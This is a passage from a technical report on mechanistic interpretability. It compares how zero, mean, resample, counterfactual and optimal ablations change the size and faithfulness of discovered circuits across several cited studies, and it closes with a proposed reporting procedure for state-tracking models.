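Resample ablation's loss is about nine times that of counterfactual patching on the name prompts, but less than three times on the year prompts. Li and Janson attribute this difference to the prompts. The year prompts all use one template, so any two differ only in the event and the years. The name prompts use many templates, so two drawn at random may have different words at nearly every position.

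Sequences of random swaps resemble the name prompts in this respect. If each action is one of six equally likely rearrangements, two independent sequences differ at five-sixths of their positions on average. Resampling should therefore carry a large penalty in a state-tracking model, although most of the difference would come from the actions themselves rather than from irrelevant wording.

### From lower loss to fewer edges

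These comparisons measure loss at a fixed number of edges, whereas comparing apparent sizes means measuring the number of edges at a fixed loss. Li and Janson plot loss against the number of edges but state the differences between ablations only as losses. Because the best loss falls as circuits grow, a curve that is lower at every size also reaches any given loss with fewer edges. The size of that reduction depends on how steeply the curve falls.

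Their comparison of search methods shows roughly how loss falls as edges are added to a circuit. With counterfactual patching on the name task, their method found a circuit of 385 edges with a loss of 0.220. This was 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss, and a 48% lower loss than the best ACDC circuit of similar size. ACDC must therefore have needed about 800 edges to reach a loss of 0.22 and had a loss of about 0.42 with 385 edges, so doubling the number of edges roughly halved its loss.

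If the same rule applied to optimal ablation, it would need about 680 edges to match the loss of a 1,000-edge circuit under counterfactual patching, and about 380 to match one under mean ablation. The rule would give 120 edges for resample ablation, but that is far outside the range of 385 to 800 edges from which the slope comes. These are estimates based on a different search method and a different ablation. They suggest that replacing the mean with the best constant could shrink the reported circuit by more than half for the same model, task and required loss.

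Li and Janson also compared the circuits their search found with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit with as many edges as the manual one had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit's on names and 42% lower on years. Under the other ablations, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones and losses 84–85% lower on names and 70–84% lower on years. They argue that careful manual work probably found the important components, so an ablation method that makes the manual circuits look poor must be adding damage of its own.

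This argument relies on the handmade circuits being accurate. Miller and colleagues showed that the evidence for the name circuit depends strongly on the test, and the constants may also make up for parts that its discoverers missed. We would expect the same result if optimal ablation measured circuits more accurately or if it gave incomplete circuits better scores.

### Copying circuits under three ablations

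In a 2026 study, Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with one ablation and tested them with others. They wanted to know whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. In their task, the model is given five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. It has to predict the sixth word by copying it from earlier in the prompt.

They divided the vocabulary into four groups by frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group. For each of the five groups, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The replacement values came from a copy of the prompt in which random words replaced the five repeated words. They call this resampling, but it is counterfactual patching in this report's terminology.

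The circuits for different frequency groups had somewhat different edges. To find out whether the differences mattered, they took the edges common to all five groups as a core. They then added the edges that appeared only in one group's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved, first on that group's words and then on the others'. If the extra edges were specialised, they should help mainly with their own group. The measure is

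$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean improvement on the other groups}}{\text{improvement on the edges' own group}}$$

They repeated this test with three ablations. The table shows the improvement in percentage points on the edges' own group, followed by the mean improvement on the other groups.

| Model | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
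| Pythia-160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

With counterfactual patching, the extra edges helped their own group about two percentage points more than they helped the other groups, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. It almost disappeared under zero ablation and was no longer significant under mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artefact of the replacement values, not a sign of weak specialisation.

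The evidence for an artefact is weaker than this suggests. Under zero ablation, the three largest models fell to near-chance accuracy, so the extra edges produced almost no improvement to compare across groups, as Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge. In the smallest model, the extra edges reduced accuracy. Only Pythia-160M shows a substantial improvement that is no larger for the edges' own group than for others.

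Under mean ablation, the advantage grew in the three largest models, to between 4.8 and 6.9 points. These differences were not statistically significant and may be noise, but that doesn't show that the effect has gone away, since the measured advantage grew. The broader conclusion that most of what the extra edges do is not specific to a frequency group holds up better, because under mean ablation they still gave other groups 66% to 96% of the benefit they gave their own.

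The accuracy of the circuits themselves is more informative about circuit size. With the replacement values used in the search, the average accuracy on each circuit's own group was 88% to 96% in the four larger models and 42% in Pythia-70M, which often fails the task even when intact. With means, circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%. In the name task, by contrast, means gave higher scores than values from a single prompt, so neither replacement consistently gives higher scores.

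A likely explanation is how Bayat Makou and colleagues edited the prompts. Each prompt has 21 positions, and the edit changes only the last five, so every activation at the first 16 is the same in both runs. An edge outside the circuit therefore still delivers the correct information about the first five words and the word to copy. Mean ablation removes this information, so the circuit has to supply it, which it didn't need to do during the search. The eight-action scan missed the earlier positions for the same reason when its pairs differed only in $a_7$.

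If this explanation is right, repeating the search with mean ablation would give larger circuits at the same accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the other ablations only to test circuits they had already found, so we can't tell from their results how much larger the circuits would be. Mean values of random words could also push the model into unfamiliar states, and some of the lost accuracy would then come from those states rather than from missing edges.

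### Keeping a component's other edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues also varied how strictly they isolated a circuit. Their edge-level test keeps only the circuit's edges, while their source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. They note that most earlier studies took the more lenient approach of evaluating circuits by component.

The core shared by all five groups was 12% to 62% accurate in the edge-level test and 51% to 99% accurate in the source-level test. The gap between the two tests was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

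This gap can change the circuit size a researcher reports. The full circuits for Pythia-1.4B have about 2,250 edges on average, and the core makes up 27% of them, or about 600. A researcher who used the source-level test could report that 600 edges are enough for near-perfect copying. In the edge-level test, the model is right only about one time in eight with those 600 edges. The same components' other connections evidently contribute much of the performance in the source-level test, but they aren't counted in the 600.

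Miller and colleagues saw the opposite on the name task, where the stricter edge-level test gave the higher score. The metrics may account for some of this. Cutting connections that oppose the right answer can raise a logit difference above 100%, but it can't improve accuracy if the model already answers correctly. The tasks also differ, since GPT-2 small has heads that suppress the copied name. One can't assume that keeping more of the model always improves the score, or that a stricter test always requires a larger circuit.

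### When the conclusion survives a change of ablation

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether the circuit for one task matters more for that task than for others. It covers six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

To build a task's circuit, the paper scores every head and MLP block on 1,000 examples and selects the highest-scoring 10% for each example. The circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of the examples. The paper does this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the effect of inserting a value from an edited input.

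It then ablates the circuit and compares the damage with that from a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, taken from outside the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

If the full model is right 80% of the time, but only 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. Necessity was clearly positive for most tasks, so the circuits did more than add to the model's general capacity.

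The circuits were not specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

These results are open to doubt because they used zero ablation. The circuits contain many MLP blocks, which make up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. If these blocks supply constants that the rest of the model relies on, zeroing them could make circuits for different tasks look equally important for every task.

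The study repeated its experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, so losing constants is unlikely to be the main reason for the low specificity. A simpler explanation is that the circuits for different tasks mostly contain the same MLP blocks.

Changing the unit had a much larger effect than changing the ablation. When the study scored individual MLP neurons instead of heads and whole blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. The neurons in a circuit also varied more from one example to the next than the components did. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 89% of each example's circuit at the component level but only 4% at the neuron level.

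However, the agreement between zero and mean ablation does not show whether the choice between them affects apparent size, because the study fixed each example's circuit at 10% of the components. It chose those components using scores from edited inputs and applied zero and mean ablation only after the circuit was complete.

Other findings also hold under several ablations even though the scores differ. In Pythia-160M, the extra edges of a frequency group had a transfer efficiency of 93% with counterfactual patching, 96% with means and nearly 100% with zeros. The underlying improvements ranged from 13 to 40 percentage points. A ratio or a comparison with a control can stay stable when the underlying accuracy changes, because the ablation may affect both quantities similarly. Circuit size is not stabilized in this way, because it depends on whether each edge or score passes a fixed threshold.

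### How much circuits vary under one ablation

The effect of a new ablation has to be compared with how much the circuit varies when the ablation stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated each search on new samples from the same frequency group, with the same ablation and threshold. In Pythia-70M, 68–73% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, compared with only 21–27% in Pythia-1.4B.

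The circuits nevertheless worked about as well on another sample's test data as on their own, with 99% to 102% of the accuracy. So if two searches with different ablations returned circuits that shared only a third of their edges, that would not show that the ablation made any difference.

The choice of threshold affects circuit size about as much as the choice of ablation method is estimated to. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried thresholds about 2.5 times apart, and moving one step up or down from the chosen value changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. The rough conversion from Li and Janson's results gives a similar factor, about 2.6, between mean and optimal ablation.

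The search method can matter just as much. In the copying task, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of the full model's accuracy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either one. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

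Li and Janson avoided this problem by using the same search method under all four ablations and comparing circuits with the same number of edges, so neither the threshold nor the algorithm can explain the gaps they found in loss. Comparing a published ACDC circuit under one ablation with a published EAP-IG circuit under another would not separate the effect of the ablation from that of the algorithm.

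## Which ablation answers which question, and how should circuit size be reported?

Comparisons that keep the search method fixed show that the choice of ablation changes the circuit found, but they can't show which circuit is right. Researchers disagree about which is right, partly because they want to know different things. Each of the main views also has problems when a model spreads its state over many positions.

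### Is the ablation part of the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the task definition, so a circuit can be optimal only for a given ablation. Their only two firm rules are to test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and to test a circuit that specifies token positions at those positions. Beyond that, they think there is often no clearly correct method, and they ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and consider which task the circuit should perform. They also recommend reporting worst-case scores alongside averages, because a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can look faithful on average.

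This view is useful for disagreements about what to hold constant, such as whether the position markers belong in the circuit for the eight-action scan. It is less useful when sizes differ because an inserted value disrupts later layers. For example, resampling kept 17 unneeded blocks in the version of the scan that guesses when a stored block contradicts the actions. One could say those 17 belong to the task of answering correctly despite a contradiction, but that was not the task under study.

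### The best constant as a general measure

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without a given component. They argue that this question determines which ablation to use. The experimenter may change only the component's value, the new value must carry no information about the input, and the result must be the best achievable under those conditions. The best constant meets all three requirements, by the proof given earlier.

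They also applied the method to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They hid the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restored the original outputs of a few layers, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back. With Gaussian noise hiding the subject, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. Replacing the noise with an optimised constant raised that peak to 42.6%, but lowered the average for five-layer windows centred on layers 15 to 23 from 7.0% to 1.7%.

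The same recall therefore looks spread over many layers with one replacement and concentrated in a few with the other. The fitting may explain part of the higher peak, because Li and Janson chose constants that made the restored runs as accurate as possible. But that should have raised the middle layers' scores too.

It is also reasonable to ask what a model does with a component, rather than how well it could perform without it. If a model stores three copies of a state and reads all three, each copy has no importance when measured by how well the model could perform without it, but an experimenter who wants to know what the model does would want all three in the circuit.

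### Paired inputs and resampling

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing key words rather than adding noise, because the edited prompt is one the model could naturally receive. Li and Janson list a 2024 paper by Heimersheim and Nanda as making the same recommendation. In factual recall, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from replacing words. On the name task, noise made one early head appear to harm the answer, although earlier work had found that this head helps by signalling a repeated name. The head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under the noise.

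Word replacement also missed some heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. With probability as the metric, noise detected one of the two heads known to signal repeated names. Word replacement detected neither, probably because both sentences in each pair repeat a name.

Some researchers favor resampling, which takes replacement values from other inputs. Chan and colleagues used it in causal scrubbing, a test they introduced in 2022. *MIB* cites them among those who argue for using values a component would actually take, which rules out noise and constants. The argument doesn't address contradictions between the values at different positions.

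As Miller and colleagues describe it, causal scrubbing also separates every path from input to output, so an experimenter can replace a component's value on one path and keep it on another. Separating every path is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. That gives $26^{12}$ paths, or about $10^{17}$, without distinguishing token positions.

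### Is mean ablation only an approximation to resampling?

Let $f(x, y)$ be the model's output when the circuit processes input $x$ and everything outside it has the values $y$ from other inputs. Mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$, and resampling computes $f(x, y)$ for one draw. One argument is that experimenters really want a third quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[f(x, y)\right]$$

which is the model's typical output when the rest of it knows nothing about $x$. On this view, mean ablation and a single resampled value are both cheap approximations, and nobody would choose a mean for its own sake. The reply is that a mean is useful in its own right, because a single resampled value pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer.

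The permutation example supports both sides. Inserting one resampled rearrangement gave an average loss of 3.8 nats, mostly because of confident wrong answers. If the experimenter instead repeats each run with many resampled rearrangements and averages the predicted probabilities before comparing them with the original prediction, the loss falls to 1.0 nats. The wrong answers differ from draw to draw, so the average equals the best possible prediction without the missing product.

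Averaging predictions over several draws doesn't require a constant that later layers can interpret. It could also give a lower loss than the best constant, since Li and Janson's proof averages losses rather than predictions. But 20 draws take 20 times as many runs, and each run can still contain contradictions between positions.

A mean can't always replace this average. In the model with two copies of a state, mean-ablating one copy leaves every answer correct, while resampling it makes 25% of answers wrong, regardless of the number of draws. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the later computation is linear in the replaced values.

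Much of the dispute goes away once one says which question the circuit should answer:

| Question | Ablation | Nodes in the eight-action scan | Main risk with a distributed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the computation need if everything else is off? | Zero | 23 | Later layers react to the zero vector |
| Which nodes carry information that varies between inputs? | Mean or resample | 15 | The mean matches no state, or the resampled value contradicts other positions |
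| Which nodes carry the effect of changing the first action? | Counterfactual | 4 | Nodes that the edit leaves unchanged go missing |
| How well could the model do without each node? | Optimal | 15 | Redundant copies look dispensable |

Optimal ablation keeps 15 nodes here because a constant can replace a marker exactly, but when a sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, no constant can match it better than chance.

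### Proving a circuit faithful over a range of replacements

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to avoid relying on a single replacement value. They call a circuit patching-robust if it stays close to the full model for every set of values that the rest of the network could produce on a whole region of inputs $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$\left\| f_C(x_j \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j) \right\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$$

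Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit, $x_j$ is a test input, $\bar{C}$ is everything outside the circuit, and $\delta$ is the allowed difference. The set $\mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$ contains the values that $\bar{C}$ takes on inputs in the region $\mathcal{Z}$.

Sampling can't check infinitely many values, so the method joins two copies of the network. One copy processes an arbitrary input from the region and passes its values for the non-circuit parts to the other, which processes $x_j$. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, then checks the whole region at once. The search considers one component at a time and removes it only if the verifier confirms that the difference stays within $\delta$.

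They compared these circuits with ones found by inserting zeros or means, then tested all of them over the same region. The table gives average circuit sizes and, in brackets, the share of circuits that passed. All verified circuits passed.

| Network | Components | Zero | Mean | Verified | Time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 20.0 (58.0%) | 19.2 (55.7%) | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
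| Traffic signs | 48 | 32.6 (38.0%) | 33.4 (40.5%) | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 65.1 (46.4%) | 64.1 (33.3%) | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 (57.1%) | 5.4 (63.3%) | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

Searching with the guarantee took far longer than the ordinary searches, which finished in less than a second, but it barely changed the circuit size. The digit circuits even became smaller. This can happen because zeros and means may lie outside the region of allowed values, so the verified test isn't simply a stricter version of the zero and mean ablation tests.

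All four are small image networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Even with a perfect verifier, the experimenter would have to choose the region. The proof would be valid for either of the following regions, but the scan's circuit would have 15 nodes if the region contained every sequence of eight actions and four if it contained only sequences that differ in $a_0$.

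Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. In one example, six nodes feed an XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. With unused nodes set to zero, three different circuits reproduce the network exactly:

- A three-node circuit is locally minimal, because removing any one node breaks it.
- A two-node circuit is subset-minimal, because removing any group of nodes breaks it.
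- A one-node circuit is the smallest possible.

Greedy search always finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test has this property under certain conditions, including that values from different inputs can always occur together. The eight-action scan doesn't meet that condition, since no sequence has $a_0 = a_1 = +1$ and a product $a_0a_1$ of −1. A greedy search on a state-tracking model could therefore return a circuit that would still be faithful without two of its nodes.

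### Scoring many circuit sizes

*MIB* tries to remove the influence of the threshold. For each search method, it evaluates circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

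The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. To compare circuits made of different units, *MIB* counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and each of the node's $d$ neurons as $1/d$ of those edges.

These scores give little weight to small circuits. Suppose one method is perfectly faithful with 0.1% of the edges, while another scores 0 up to 1% and is perfectly faithful from 2% up. In GPT-2 small, the first needs about 32 edges and the second about 650. Their CMD scores differ by 0.014, because circuits with less than 2% of the edges occupy a fiftieth of the axis. A reader interested in apparent size therefore needs to see the faithfulness curve as well as the area.

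The scores still depend on the ablation, since *MIB* uses counterfactual inputs for every evaluation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when the search also used counterfactual inputs, 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used optimised constants. *MIB* describes this as expected because the counterfactual search most closely resembles the evaluation. The order was different on a model with a known circuit, where the score measures how well a method ranks the true edges and 1 is perfect. Counterfactual inputs scored 0.73, means 0.78 and optimised constants 0.77. These differences are small, but they suggest that some of the advantage of counterfactual inputs on the name task came from matching the evaluation.

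Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) write in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Their software therefore reports six kinds of check instead of a single score.

The replacement also affects $f$ through its normalisation, because it changes the fully ablated model's score. If the full model's logit difference is 3 and full ablation gives −2, a circuit with a difference of 2 scores 0.8, as in the first worked example. If full ablation with means gives 0 instead, the same circuit output scores 0.67. Reports should therefore include the unnormalised values.

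### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit can also match the model on average while giving different answers on the inputs the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measure agreement separately on inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. $A_{\mathrm{ok}}$ is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit reproduces, and $A_{\mathrm{err}}$ is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

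The table gives both for the name task in GPT-2 small, with $A_{\mathrm{ok}}$ first. The single-sentence values come from a sentence with three different names.

| Circuit | Mean | Single sentence | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade, 26 heads | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% | 100% / 10.0% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% / 11.8% | 91.5% / 24.8% | 99.7% / 8.1% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% / 41.7% | 97.8% / 51.4% | 99.8% / 44.0% |

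Under mean ablation, the handmade circuit recovered 96% of the logit difference but only 15% of the errors. Optimised constants gave the best agreement on correct answers and, for two of the three circuits, the worst on errors. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong, so preserving its mistakes does little to lower the average loss that the constants are chosen to minimise. This is some evidence against judging an ablation only by how low a loss it gives.

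With single-sentence values, the circuits reproduced more of the model's errors but were also less accurate. Because there are only two possible names, a circuit that is wrong more often will match more of the model's errors by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both shares, the number of prompts used to calculate each, the circuit size and the ablation method.

Requiring a circuit to reproduce errors can greatly increase its size. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the handmade circuit, counting each head separately at each position. Adding 63 of these head-position pairs raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reached a median of 29.3% agreement on errors. The circuit grew from 26 pairs to 89, although the ablation method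 stayed the same.

Many of the errors depended on the object in the prompt, which shouldn't affect the name the model predicts. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing the added heads' information from the original object with information from the word "snack" restored the right name. A circuit that explains only the model's successes can leave out this influence, but it has to be included if the circuit is meant to explain the model's behaviour, errors included.

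This test should work better for state tracking than for names, because a circuit is less likely to match a wrong answer by chance when there are six or 120 possible orders. An error with the right parity but the wrong cluster would also show which part of the computation had failed. Finding enough errors is difficult, however. If the model is wrong on 1% of sequences, collecting 500 errors takes about 50,000 sequences, and $A_{\mathrm{err}}$ is undefined if the model is always right. Longer sequences would produce more errors, though perhaps of a different kind.

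### A reporting procedure for state tracking

The procedure below is this report's synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Compute estimates are for the earlier example, a 12-layer model with 100 positions and 500 test sequences. Ablating each of the model's 1,200 residual-stream vectors separately takes 600,000 short runs per ablation method.

1. Plot size against faithfulness for each ablation. Ranking the vectors with zeros, means, resampled values and counterfactual values takes 2.4 million runs. Testing each ranking at ten sizes under all four ablations takes only another 80,000, and shows how much a circuit depends on using the same ablation for search and test. Report the smallest size that reaches each of several faithfulness levels, with the raw accuracy. Optimal ablation needs a new fit at every size, so it may be affordable at only a few.

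2. Vary the position and number of edits. Editing each of the 100 positions in turn takes about 30 million runs, since an edit can't affect earlier positions. Eight positions spread over the sequence take at most 4.8 million, and each additional number of edits costs the same again. Report the circuit for each edit as well as their union, and check the union on new sequences. If an irrelevant node has a 1% chance of passing each test, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 independent tests.

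3. Match and mismatch partial features. For parity, this means one set of pairs whose final states share a parity and one set whose final states don't, at a cost of 1.2 million runs. Report the nodes that appear in only one set. Matching pairs by cluster costs more, since the clusters differ between trained models.

4. Ablate positions jointly. Replacing every run of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neighbouring positions in each layer takes 2.9 million runs per ablation. This can miss copies that are far apart, and testing every pair within a layer takes about 30 million. Take the values for each joint replacement from a single sequence.

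5. Check for unnatural activations where the ablations disagree. For each disputed node, repeat the run while keeping later neurons within their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did. This doubles the number of runs for those nodes and also requires clean runs to measure the ranges. Then average the predictions over many resampled values, which takes a million runs for 100 nodes with 20 draws each. If a node's effect mostly disappears, confident wrong answers probably caused it. A remaining effect could come from missing information or from a contradiction. Neither check reliably detects pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range.

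An experimenter who can't run all five steps should start by adding the second and third to an ordinary circuit search, because no threshold can recover nodes that the chosen pairs leave unchanged. With eight edited positions and one edit per pair, those two steps take at most six million runs, two and a half times as many as the basic comparison of four ablations.
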